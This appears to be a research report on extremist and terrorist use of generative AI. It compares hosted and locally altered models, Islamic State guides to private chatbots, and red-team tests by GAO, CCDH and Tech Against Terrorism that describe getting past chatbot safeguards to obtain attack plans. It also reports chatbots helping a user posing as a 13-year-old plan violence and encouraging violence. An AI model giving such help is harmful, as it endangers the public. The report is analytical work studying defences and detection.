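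They accept that AI makes producing propaganda and researching targets faster and cheaper. But terrorists could already scout targets online from a laptop, and chatbots can mislead them by inventing facts. Using a chatbot may also leave evidence for the police. The authors find little sign that AI has led terrorists to new methods of attack, and stress that chemical and biological weapons would still require great skill.

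AI tools are easy to get in most places because many are free and simple to use, but access is uneven. Only 13% of people in Chad and fewer than 20% in Mozambique used the internet in 2025. The authors doubt that more propaganda will produce more recruits when everyone is competing for the same limited attention. They conclude that AI offers terrorists gains in efficiency, with little evidence so far of a fundamental change.

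The article is strongest on the gap between what terrorists could do in theory and what they have done, and weakest on the evidence about planning and research. It calls this subject "curiously under-researched" and cites a review of 28 studies, only one of which addressed the benefits of easier access to information, and only in passing. With so little research, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that cases are rare.

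In September 2025, Wells suggested that ideology might help explain why terrorists had been slower to adopt AI than organised criminals, who had quickly used it for fraud, fake identity documents and abusive images. He also suggested that terrorists in the worst-affected parts of the world might be satisfied with the methods they had. He thought cost could not easily explain the difference, since many tools are free. He doubted that content moderation explained it, because platforms were unlikely to stop AI-made propaganda while letting other propaganda through. He considered a group's age and hierarchy incomplete explanations, since some old and hierarchical criminal groups had adopted AI successfully.

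In a CSIS analysis published on the same day as the Boko Haram study, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect AI to lower barriers by letting people with little training do work that once required experts. But they also describe terrorist groups as conservative about new methods, because a failed experiment wastes scarce resources and can expose members to the authorities. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the previous decade. They call AI's likely effect on planning "evolutionary rather than transformational" and expect a modest rise in the competence of lower-level attackers.

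These three assessments are not fully independent. The CSIS brief quotes Glazzard and his co-authors on the danger of speculation, and all three drew on much the same public record, which contained little direct testimony from inside an armed group.

### Which of these claims survive?

The interviews do more damage to claims about how slowly groups adopt AI than to claims about how little it helps them.

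| Claim | Made by | After the Boko Haram interviews |
|---|---|---|
| African groups use AI with little sophistication | GNET | Much weaker for Boko Haram |
| Adoption has been slow and haphazard | Wells | Weaker: both factions built organised units |
| Groups in the worst-affected regions are content with existing methods | Wells | Wrong for Boko Haram, untested elsewhere |
| Scarcity and fear of detection discourage experiments | CSIS | Weaker: both factions invested in AI despite these pressures |
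| AI lowers barriers for people with little training | CSIS | Plausible, but largely untested |
| AI brings efficiency, with little evidence of a transformation | Glazzard and colleagues | Still stands |
| Chemical and biological weapons still require great skill | Glazzard and colleagues | Still stands |

The evidence on Boko Haram weakens Wells's account most. The group operates in one of the regions worst affected by terrorism, and its factions were training commanders two years before he wrote. He could not have known this, because their units worked in secret and had no reason to publicize what they did. Some of the slow adoption he set out to explain may have been adoption that outsiders were slow to discover. Still, one movement's experience does not show that most groups were doing the same.

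In the interviews, former Boko Haram members describe many operational needs for generative AI, from identifying captured equipment to finding out why a raid had failed. Their accounts also contradict an unpublished 2026 paper by the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer, as described by Glazzard and his co-authors. Hegghammer observed that jihadists appeared not to be using generative AI and suggested that they had no operational need for it.

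The figures on internet access also look less reassuring now, because they measure how many people in a country are online, and an armed group needs only a few members online. Five people with laptops can answer questions for hundreds of others, which is roughly how the Boko Haram units worked.

The interviews are less useful for testing the CSIS claim about barriers. Byman and Subrahmanian mainly expect AI to help inexperienced people, whereas Boko Haram gave it to bomb-makers, engineers and commanders and kept it from the lower ranks. The study suggests that chatbots can help experienced people solve particular problems, but it provides little evidence that they can replace experience.

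In December 2026, Byman introduced Juelich's article in Lawfare by writing that Boko Haram had used AI to "make itself more deadly". Several interviewees believed this, and it may be true, but the claim goes further than the study, which does not measure AI's effect on the group's attacks.

The conclusion that AI makes armed groups more efficient but does not transform them still stands, because the interviews offer no comparison that could overturn it. Nearly all the uses that former members described improved things Boko Haram already did: making bombs, repairing weapons, raiding bases and reviewing mistakes. The factions also chose cheap, widely available products, as Glazzard and his co-authors would have predicted.

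Their warning about speculation applies less well to this study. They point out that fears of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that years of warnings about cyberterrorism have not been followed by a single destructive attack that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation. Those fears and warnings concerned what terrorists might do, whereas Juelich's interviewees described what they say they had already done. The warning about speculation still holds for the interviewees' remarks on mass-casualty weapons.

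Greater efficiency can also make armed groups deadlier. Byman and Subrahmanian note that small improvements matter when a capable group is already carrying out many attacks. A chatbot that saves an amateur an hour of searching may not affect whether an attack succeeds, but the same help over hundreds of operations by a group as active as Boko Haram could result in a considerable number of deaths without giving the group any new capability.

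## Which reported uses ran on hosted services, and which on local models?

Most extremist use that researchers can trace to a particular tool ran on a hosted service. The clearest case of extremists altering a downloaded model dates from 2023. A more recent case, which NPR cited as an example of people experimenting with altered models, appears to involve a website whose operator could have read the request. Many other reports don't name the tool, so it is unknown whether it was hosted or local.

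### Rules for sorting a report

A use counts as hosted if the report names a product that people can reach only through a company's servers, such as ChatGPT or Viggle. Account records, a paid subscription or a blocked account also point to a hosted service. Neves found sovereign citizens, who deny that the government has authority over them, splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenAI would have had records of the account, the payment and the requests.

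A use counts as local if the report names weights the user downloaded or describes a set-up that works without the internet. Otherwise, it counts as unknown.

A blocked account is much better evidence of where a model ran than a refusal or a label such as "uncensored" or "open-source". "Uncensored" describes only a model's answers, an open-source model may run on somebody else's server, and an unaltered local model can refuse requests too. HSToday reports that Boko Haram's AI users switched accounts when one was blocked or became risky to use, which they would not have needed to do with a model on their own laptops.

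When a use is labelled hosted, a company could have seen the request but may not have noticed it or known who sent it. Neves describes a cybercrime group that used exposed credentials to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and sold the access to others. Microsoft could see what those buyers typed, but its records would have linked the requests to the customers whose credentials had leaked.

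### Names that fit more than one route

DeepSeek is the name of a Chinese company, its chatbot app and its downloadable models, so the name alone doesn't show whether someone used a hosted service or a local model.

Former Boko Haram members named DeepSeek among their tools. They most likely used it through the hosted app, since their factions had accounts and paid subscriptions. The full-size DeepSeek models are also far too large for an ordinary laptop, although smaller versions will run on one. But HSToday's summary of the study doesn't specify which accounts were for which tools, so DeepSeek's classification as hosted is less certain than ChatGPT's.

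Meta's hosted and downloadable products are easier to tell apart because they have different names. Meta AI is an assistant that runs on the company's servers, and Llama is the name of its downloadable models. The interviewees named Meta AI, which suggests they used the hosted service, unless they were using the name loosely.

The reported use of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, is harder to classify. Bolpagni (2025), in *AI-powered Translation*, describes a video that a user posted in May 2025 in an Islamic State chat room with more than 10,800 members. The video had English subtitles over an Arabic reading of an editorial from *al-Naba*, the group's weekly newsletter. According to the accompanying comment, the producer had used Whisper to transcribe and translate the audio. Anyone can download Whisper, but OpenAI also sells access to it as a service, and it is unclear from the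 comment which version the producer used. Bolpagni recommends that AI providers monitor use and restrict access for people making terrorist content. OpenAI could do that for its paid service but not for a copy on the producer's computer.

The most misleading case is one NPR cited in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 report on models without safeguards. A user in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about the explosives needed to destroy a New York skyscraper. NPR included this in what it called "growing anecdotal evidence" of people experimenting with altered models.

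The Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online*, the original account, identifies the tool as Uncensored AI, a platform with a free version and a paid one that accepts cryptocurrency. That describes a hosted service. It may well run an altered open-weight model, but its operator could still have seen the question.

It is also unclear whether the conversation was genuine. The user claimed that the paid version would give instructions for making explosives. Researchers at the Counter Extremism Project asked the free version for such instructions and did not get them. They did not report testing the paid version, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

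### Twelve reported uses

The table applies these rules to reported uses in propaganda, translation, imagery and planning. The last column rates the evidence that each use took place, which can be strong even when the route is unknown. For instance, nobody doubts that Islamic State supporters have made news bulletins with animated presenters, but ADF describes the tools only as cheap and easy to use, which leaves open whether they were hosted or local.

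| Use | Tool named | Route | Who could have seen the request | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos of attackers dancing | Viggle AI | Hosted | Viggle | Strong: the free version leaves a watermark |
| Islamic State news bulletins with animated presenters | None | Unknown | Unknown | Strong: researchers have the videos |
| Nearly 8,000 images on two far-right Telegram channels | None | Unknown | Unknown | Fairly strong: both channels specialised in AI images |
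| Antisemitic chatbots on 4chan | LLaMA | Local, altered | Only the user | Moderate: screenshots and tutorials |
| English subtitles for an *al-Naba* editorial | Whisper | Unknown, possibly local | OpenAI, another host or nobody | Moderate: a comment posted with the finished video |
| Companionship before the Windsor Castle break-in | Replika | Hosted | Replika's operator | Strong: a court examined the messages |
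| Research before the Las Vegas explosion | ChatGPT | Hosted | OpenAI | Strong: police reviewed the requests |
| Help with the Pirkkala attacker's manifesto | ChatGPT | Hosted | OpenAI | Moderate: a news report |
| Boko Haram's weapons and tactics | Six chatbots | Hosted, less certainly for DeepSeek | The companies running them | Moderate: interviews with former members |
| Missile software in northern Yemen | Claude Code | Hosted | Anthropic | Strong: company records |
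| Drone modification by al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali | None | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: researchers' belief, as reported by DW |
| Question about explosives in a pro-Islamic State chat room | Uncensored AI | Hosted | The platform's operator | Weak: the user's own claim |

Seven of the twelve uses ran on hosted services, one ran on a local model, and four are unknown. These are prominent cases rather than a random sample, so the proportions are weak evidence about extremist use as a whole. Two of the cases, the Las Vegas explosion and the missile work in Yemen, are borderline under the definition of extremist use.

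### Altered models on the far right

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 only to approved users. About a week later, someone posted a link on 4chan that let anybody download it. Siegel (2023) reports in *‘RedPilled AI’* that 4chan users shared tutorials on running and customising the model. Within two weeks of the leak, they had substantially altered it. They also posted screenshots of its antisemitic answers.

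For *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Koblentz-Stenzler (2024) monitored 4chan, 8chan, the social network Gab and several far-right publications between April and July 2023. Users with technical skills were still fine-tuning open models, while others recommended ready-made ones. They widely shared one of these, GPT4Chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained in 2022 on posts from 4chan's politics board.

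This is good evidence that people on far-right forums used altered models, but weaker evidence of extremist use in the strict sense, because the users were anonymous and some may have been trolls with no interest in violence. The screenshots also can't show whether a model ran on a home computer or a rented server, though a local model is the best guess because the weights were downloaded.

Some of the same 4chan users also worked with hosted tools. Siegel describes chatbots that caricatured a Black woman and a young left-wing activist. The users made such characters with both LLaMA and Character.AI, a hosted service for creating chatbot personalities, and seem to have used whichever tool would produce the character.

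The far right has an ideological reason to want its own models. Many of the users Koblentz-Stenzler monitored believed in "Tay's Law", the idea that any sufficiently advanced AI will become a white supremacist unless someone censors it. They named it after Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began denying the Holocaust in 2016 after 4chan users flooded it with offensive material. Believers see a refusal as proof of censorship and an altered model as the honest version.

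Further signs of local use from 2024 are less specific. Borgonovo (2024), in *Weapons of Mass Hate Dissemination*, writes that extreme-right Telegram channels had developed their own language models or modified existing ones. In one example, a user posted instructions for running an "unbiased" model, along with the model's review of an accelerationist manifesto. In another, an eco-fascist channel posted a chatbot's answers to questions about explosives. Borgonovo doesn't name either model, so both belong in the unknown category, though the first may well have been local.

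In February 2026, the open-source intelligence analyst Sarah Womer described a project to create a Nazi chatbot. Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026) reports that the project combined the model with a gaming environment, planned to use cryptocurrency, and sought recruits in the United States, Germany and Argentina. The article calls this a recruitment-to-radicalisation pipeline, which is premature because it also says the project was at an early stage. It gives no evidence that anybody had used the model.

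CSIS expects terrorist organisations to rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open-source tools rather than build advanced systems of their own. This seems right, because a group that wants a model to repeat its ideology can fine-tune an existing one far more cheaply than it can train a new one.

No publicly known case involving a local model is comparable to the Las Vegas case, in which police could examine what an attacker had asked. Such a case would require a seized computer with the model still on it, and preferably the saved conversations. The strongest evidence of local use therefore concerns hateful text from 2023, when local models were much weaker and harder to alter than they are now.

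### Advice, boasts and demonstrations

Reports about extremists and local models often mix actual use with what somebody recommended or claimed. Rinaldo Nazzaro, the founder of the neo-Nazi group The Base, recommended a model to followers who needed information from a "totally uncensored AI". 404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI* reports that his posts got little engagement. Its reporters had seen no evidence of what neo-Nazis were generating with the model, if anything. The posts show that an extremist leader saw a use for such a model, but they don't establish that any follower tried it.

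Koblentz-Stenzler found a 4chan user listing the ways an uncensored model could help people learn about targets and bombs, and another who claimed to know how to train facial recognition for attack drones. Boasts are common on anonymous forums, and neither post shows that anyone had done these things. Both are examples of people discussing the use of AI for attacks, although Koblentz-Stenzler writes that far-right actors "use new AI models to plan kinetic attacks".

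Researchers' tests help to show what extremists could get from a model, but they don't document extremist use, because researchers typed the requests. *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (Swindle, 2025) covers a study in which the Anti-Defamation League, which monitors antisemitism, tested 17 language models with antisemitic and dangerous requests. The models included downloadable ones from Google, Microsoft and Meta. Deutscher Präventionstag reports on a similar test of 27 models by Tech Against Terrorism.

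GNET reports that Jonathan Hall, Britain's reviewer of terrorism laws, talked to a chatbot on Character.AI, a hosted service. The chatbot's creator had described it as a senior Islamic State commander, and it tried to recruit Hall. The experiment shows that somebody made the chatbot and that it would answer, but not whether the creator supported Islamic State or whether anyone vulnerable ever spoke to it.

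### What Islamic State guides recommend

Islamic State supporters have published guides to using AI securely since 2023. Published accounts of these guides describe advice on choosing and using hosted services rather than offline models.

The 2023 guide that Tech Against Terrorism found was about ChatGPT. In April 2025, the Qimam Electronic Foundation (QEF), a pro-Islamic State outlet, published another guide, in English and Arabic. Marzuk and Green (2025) report in *AI Through the Lens of ISIS* that this guide listed tools for purposes such as generating text and analysing images, and warned that AI services collect large amounts of personal data.

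*Light of Darkness* (Nunez-Guerra, 2025) describes a June 2025 bulletin from Islamic State's Afghanistan-centred branch that compared ChatGPT, Bing AI, DeepSeek and Brave Leo, the assistant in the Brave web browser. It compared how each service stores data and whether users can control its memory. The bulletin recommended Brave Leo for sensitive questions because of its anonymous mode, and advised against Bing and DeepSeek for anything sensitive because their handling of data was unclear.

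In September 2025, QEF endorsed another hosted assistant, Lumo, made by Proton, which is known for encrypted email. QEF stressed that even Proton cannot read stored conversations. Marzuk and Green (2025), in *How ISIS is Adopting AI Vol. 2*, call this the first time Islamic State's media ecosystem had promoted a specific AI tool, but the Afghan branch had recommended Brave Leo three months earlier. They also describe QEF as Islamic State's media arm, whereas Bolpagni classes it as "non-institutional", meaning outside the group's official media. Marzuk and Green work for Alice, which sells AI safety testing and so has a commercial interest in the threat.

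Newser's *ISIS Offshoot Wants Members to 'Responsibly' Tap Into AI* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting, says the Afghan branch more recently told followers not to give chatbots names, files or questions that could identify them. This advice only makes sense if someone else might read the conversation.

These guides may avoid local models because their readers wanted something that worked immediately on a phone, and perhaps also because downloadable models seemed too weak. Neither reason will necessarily last, since running and altering models has become much easier. Neves has seen Islamic State supporters on Rocket.Chat, a messaging platform, asking for help with "dark" language models. The term usually refers to models that sellers promote for crime, often by subscription, so this interest doesn't necessarily mean that supporters are moving to local models.

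The guides show what their authors wanted supporters to do. Nunez-Guerra and Marzuk and Green don't establish how many readers followed the advice. If many did, companies would hold less information about those readers, but most of them would still be using hosted services.

The jihadist guides are mainly about avoiding surveillance, while users of the far-right forums wanted a model that would agree with them or answer anything. A private hosted assistant could meet the first demand without meeting the second. An altered local model could meet both, which is a reason to expect more extremists to try one.

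### Hosts that are unwilling or out of reach

Some operators of hosted services don't want to refuse requests or close accounts. The best-known example is Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The Counter Extremism Project reported in January 2024 that Gab had launched 81 AI characters that month, including Adolf Hitler. One modelled on a follower of the white supremacist Nick Fuentes encouraged Holocaust denial. Gilbert, in *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, counted 91 characters the following month and found that Gab had instructed its default chatbot, Arya, to believe that accounts of the Holocaust were exaggerated.

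Gab instructed its chatbot, Arya, to produce Holocaust denial, so a user who wants it has no safeguard to get past. Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, advertised the chatbot's lack of censorship as "a foundational feature" in an email quoted by the Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism. Gab's AI has also begun to answer users on X. X can remove those replies or suspend the account, but it has no control over Gab's own site.

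These reports document what Gab offers, not what violent extremists have done with it. Gab's chatbots are good evidence that the company is unwilling to restrict propaganda, but much weaker evidence that it would be unwilling to act against attack planning. A company that promotes Holocaust denial might still report a user who was planning a murder.

Some operators of AI tools belong to the networks they serve. Neves found AI tools on sale in nihilistic networks, where violence often has no clear ideology. One was advertised as able to uncover people's private details within seconds. Its website had a sign-in page and several price levels, like an ordinary software company's, but an earlier version listed the administrator of a sextortion channel as a contact. The operator of such a site may be able to see every request but has little reason to report its own customers.

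Outsiders may still have some influence over a hostile host. If its chatbot relies on a model that another company runs, that company can cut off access. If the host runs open weights on rented servers, the server company can end the contract. A host that owns its servers is harder to stop, and one that takes cryptocurrency and hides its operators may be hard to identify.

Proton may be willing to act against terrorists, but if its description of Lumo is accurate, its staff can't search stored conversations after a tip from the police. DeepSeek can presumably read what people type into its app, but because it is a Chinese company, police in Nigeria or the United States can't easily compel it to hand over records.

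### How missed cases distort the shares

Researchers probably miss a larger share of local cases than hosted ones, because local use leaves no company records. The invented numbers below show how much this could matter.

| Invented example | Hosted | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Cases researchers have seen | 10 | 1 |
| Proportion of all cases they detect | One half | One tenth |
| Implied total | 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 | 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 |
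| Share of the cases seen | 91% | 9% |
| Share of the implied total | 67% | 33% |

In this example, local models account for one in eleven detected cases but one in three of all cases. Hosted services still have the larger share, and local use would equal it only if researchers detected just one in twenty local cases.

Only the ratio between the two detection rates affects the shares. If researchers also detected only a tenth of hosted cases, the implied totals would be 100 hosted and 10 local cases, and the local share would return to 9%. This is plausible because AI companies miss some misuse and publish only some of what they find.

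A single observed case is also an unreliable basis for an estimate. If there were ten cases of local model use and researchers had a one-in-ten chance of finding each, they would find none about 35% of the time. Dividing zero by any detection rate still gives zero, so the empty record would look like evidence that nobody was using local models.

Four of the twelve reported uses in the table are unknown cases, so the local share could be anywhere from one in twelve, if all four were hosted, to five in twelve, if all were local. Police could narrow that range by recording whether they searched a suspect's devices for downloaded models, and by publishing the result even when they found none.

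## How well do hosted services refuse, detect and report extremist use?

Hosted services refuse many requests for help with violence, but tests in 2025 and 2026 found that a persistent user can often get help anyway. There is much less evidence on how well companies notice dangerous users or warn the police. In the best-documented case, OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before the attack but failed to tell the police.

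### Four ways a company can respond

A hosted service can refuse a request, detect a pattern across several conversations, close the account, or alert the police.

Refusing a request takes seconds, which makes it quicker than detecting or reporting extremist use. An unnecessary refusal usually does little harm, because the user, such as a novelist, can rephrase the request.

To detect a pattern, a service has to look at an account's messages over days or weeks. A question about when a festival opens is ordinary, but it looks different if the same account spent the previous week praising a mass murderer. A filter that checks each message separately would miss the connection.

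Closing an account ends the user's access, but the company can no longer see what that person does next. Alerting the police brings in people who can visit the user and check for weapons, but it can also do the most damage if the company is wrong about the user.

According to DW, OpenAI's automated systems scan content in real time and flag serious cases for human reviewers. The company can restrict or ban the user's account, and it may give account data to the police if it identifies a credible threat.

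### The US government's covert test

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tried to get attack plans from the four most-used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The companies did not know about the test. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four chatbots produced a workable plan, each in under 12 hours.

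GAO randomly assigned each of the four chatbots to one of two scenarios. Two chatbots produced plans for bombings intended to kill many people. The other two produced plans for attacking the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. All four suggested specific targets. Two gave an exact date and time, and one gave only a season. GAO withheld its prompts and the technical details, and did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

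In every test, the chatbot platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but GAO's investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. GAO's table of results doesn't record whether any company considered alerting the police.

The investigators checked the plans by doing their own research, visiting sites and consulting experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad (ABC News, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*, 2026). They found some mistakes. One plan put roads in the wrong place, and in another case high walls would have made the targets hard to see (Mascaro, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, 2026). GAO still judged all four plans sufficient to carry out an attack.

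GAO accepts that the information wasn't new, but is concerned that the chatbots assembled in hours what might otherwise take weeks or months. Saving that much time would count as uplift. However, GAO's summary doesn't describe a comparison team working with a search engine, so the size of the saving is a judgement rather than a measurement.

GAO ran only one test per chatbot, so its results can't show which is safest. Four successes out of four is also a small sample. An effort like this that worked only half the time would still succeed in all four attempts about one time in 16.

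One company analysed more than 300 of GAO's prompts, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). It found that about a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals, and in the rest the chatbot steered the user towards something less harmful. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the investigators had got the dangerous information they wanted. Both accounts can be right, because someone who asks hundreds of questions needs only a few useful answers.

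Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the spring, though only a repeat of the test would show by how much. Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the investigation, plans to hold hearings on AI risks in January 2027.

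### Ten chatbots and a supposed 13-year-old

GAO's investigators tried to defeat the safeguards. An earlier test, run by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) with CNN in late 2025, looked at how chatbots respond to a user who makes little effort to hide what they want. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the testers posed as 13-year-olds and tried 18 scenarios on each of ten chatbots. The scenarios included school shootings, bombings of religious buildings and assassinations.

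The testers also planted clues about the user's motives. ASIS International reports that these included racist remarks, antisemitic ideas and incel slang. The clues made the test more informative because a chatbot had to connect them with the user's later requests.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in all of them and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently tried to talk the user out of violence, which it did in 76% of responses. Character.AI encouraged violence seven times.

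OpenAI and Google objected that they had introduced new models since the test, and Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem. These are fair reasons not to apply the percentages to today's chatbots, but they do not explain why products already available to the public responded so badly to a user posing as a child.

Gizmodo found the results troubling but described the study as limited in scope and statistical rigour. The word "helped" is also hard to interpret. In one case, ChatGPT offered campus maps to a user who had asked about school violence. That is a bad response to a teenager showing warning signs, but many schools and universities publish such maps. The CCDH percentages are therefore better evidence of whether chatbots recognise danger than of how much they add to an attacker's abilities.

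### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published what it calls the first benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) built specifically for terrorist and violent extremist misuse. The organisation put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, each as a single question in English with no follow-up. To judge whether an answer gave uplift, it compared the answer with what a competent person could find by searching the web for a similar time.

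The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content, which the organisation calls hedged compliance. About a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help beyond an ordinary search, so roughly three-quarters of the 43% that fell short of a full refusal must have been useful to an attacker.

Averages across the 27 models are a poor guide to the big hosted services, because 23 of the models were open-weight. Two of those 23 had been stripped of safeguards and complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Excluding these two would raise the full-refusal rate from 57% to about 61%, assuming each model received the same number of prompts. A company's app may also apply its own filters.

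Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, followed closely by a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Apart from the two safety-stripped models, two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that being open or closed was not what separated the safer models from the less safe ones. Each model was tested on only about 90 prompts across 26 types of misuse, so the results are more reliable for broad comparisons than for judging one model on one subject.

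Refusals also depended heavily on the subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives and other edged weapons, buying firearms, or improvised chemical weapons. GNET argues that AI companies concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that escape human control, and give too little weight to terrorists. That could explain the results for knives and guns, but not the result for improvised chemical weapons, which fall within an area the companies say they take seriously.

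The models also responded differently depending on the user's stated purpose. They complied 17% of the time when the prompt gave a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when it gave research as the reason for the same technical request.

Treating researchers differently makes some sense, since many people study terrorism for a living and a chatbot that refused them all would be much less useful. But a model usually can't check whether a user is a researcher, and an attacker has no reason to be honest. The 17% figure therefore better reflects how models respond to careless or candid users, while the 42% figure better reflects how they respond to users who lie.

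Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark tested only 26 of the roughly 150 types of misuse the organisation has identified. The organisation calls the results a conservative floor because real users can ask again after a refusal. That is reasonable for the amount of help a persistent user could get from these models. But the results may not be a floor for harm, because the benchmark used deliberately harmful requests that most people never make.

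### Refusals, usable help and harm

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. It doesn't measure how much the model's other answers would help an attacker. Suppose two chatbots each receive 100 harmful requests. One refuses 90 and gives detailed, accurate answers to the other ten. The second refuses only 50 and answers the rest with facts from a school encyclopaedia. The first would be more useful to an attacker, despite its higher refusal rate.

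Users who keep trying can get more from a chatbot than its test scores suggest. If a chatbot refused 90% of requests and each attempt were independent, a user who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of at least one answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses once may be likely to refuse a similar request. Even so, the calculation helps explain how Claude could do well in the other two tests but produce a workable attack plan for GAO.

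Repeated attempts also give the company more chances to detect misuse. Ten refused requests for help with an attack are a stronger warning than one, if the system links them. A service that is mediocre at refusing but good at detecting misuse could therefore be safer than one that refuses more often but keeps no record of requests.

Neither measure captures real-world harm directly, because harm depends on what a violent user does with an answer. The testers did not intend to attack anyone, so their results cannot show how often an answer leads to harm. A company could halve the number of dangerous answers without preventing an attack if the few people who would have used them found the information elsewhere.

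Single-question tests also miss the influence a chatbot can have over weeks of conversation. In the Windsor Castle case, the chatbot both reassured the intruder and told him that his purpose was to live. Windeler and Rice describe a benchmark that the Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are developing to assess how chatbots behave in conversations about radicalisation to violence. A useful version would make the same request early and late in a conversation to test whether the chatbot becomes more agreeable as the user tells it more about themselves.

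Someone who has started to talk about killing classmates might benefit more from a reply that challenges the idea and suggests whom to call than from a plain refusal.

### What OpenAI did before and after Tumbler Ridge

The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 killed eight people and injured 27, according to The Standard. It had no clear ideological motive, so it is not strictly a case of extremist use. But it led to the most detailed public account of how an AI company decided whether to report a dangerous user, and a company would face much the same decision with an extremist.

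OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities" but did not refer it.

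OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that, at the time, it referred an account only if the account indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The Standard quotes a version with "or" instead of "and", which would be much easier to meet, but O'Leary also describes a test that required both.

Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* states that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, relied on press reports, but the company has confirmed that it considered a referral.

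OpenAI may have been right under its own rule that the danger was not imminent, since the attack was eight months away. If so, the problem was the rule itself. Someone months from an attack may not have chosen a date, and is unlikely to tell a chatbot if they have, so a rule that requires imminence will tend to miss people when the police have the most time to intervene.

It is unclear how much evidence the reviewers had in June 2025. Follman (2026), in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, quotes the chatbot as telling the shooter, "You can still be twisted", and advising the shooter to be clever about it. The quotation doesn't establish what the reviewers saw, but it suggests that ChatGPT's replies were a problem as well as OpenAI's decision about contacting the police.

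O'Leary's letter describes changes to how OpenAI decides on referrals. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would have referred the account under these criteria.

OpenAI wrote in the letter that it began working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago". The letter is dated 16 days after the attack, so at least some of this work came before the attack. OpenAI doesn't mention reviewing accounts it had already banned under the old rule. Such a review might have led staff back to this account in time to act. Whenever a company lowers its threshold, it should probably recheck its most serious past bans.

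OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police, point distressed users to local helplines, improve its detection of banned people who return, and periodically review the thresholds in its automated systems. Canadian ministers had met the company two days earlier and called the meeting "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police.

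British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The province argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The suit also accuses the company of failing to deliver promised safety reforms (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

A call could have prompted the police to visit. Whether it would have prevented the attack depends on what officers would have found, what the law would have let them do, and whether the effect would have lasted eight months. The province's wording ("could have") is therefore easier to defend than a claim that the call would have saved eight lives. A company should still make such calls when it has good evidence, because the police can't investigate a threat they don't know about.

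### How many innocent people would a company report?

OpenAI's old threshold looks indefensible in hindsight, but judging users before an attack is harder because real attackers are extremely rare among a chatbot's users. The invented numbers below show why this rarity matters even when the detection software is very good.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack and have discussed it with the chatbot. The software flags nine of those ten, and wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent users. Staff review every flagged account and use either a strict or a looser threshold for reporting users to the police.

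| Invented example | Real attackers | Innocent users | Real attackers as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 99,999,990 | 1 in 10 million |
| Users the software flags | 9 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| Users staff report under a strict threshold | 3 | 10 | About 1 in 4 |
| Users staff report under a looser threshold | 8 | 1,000 | About 1 in 126 |

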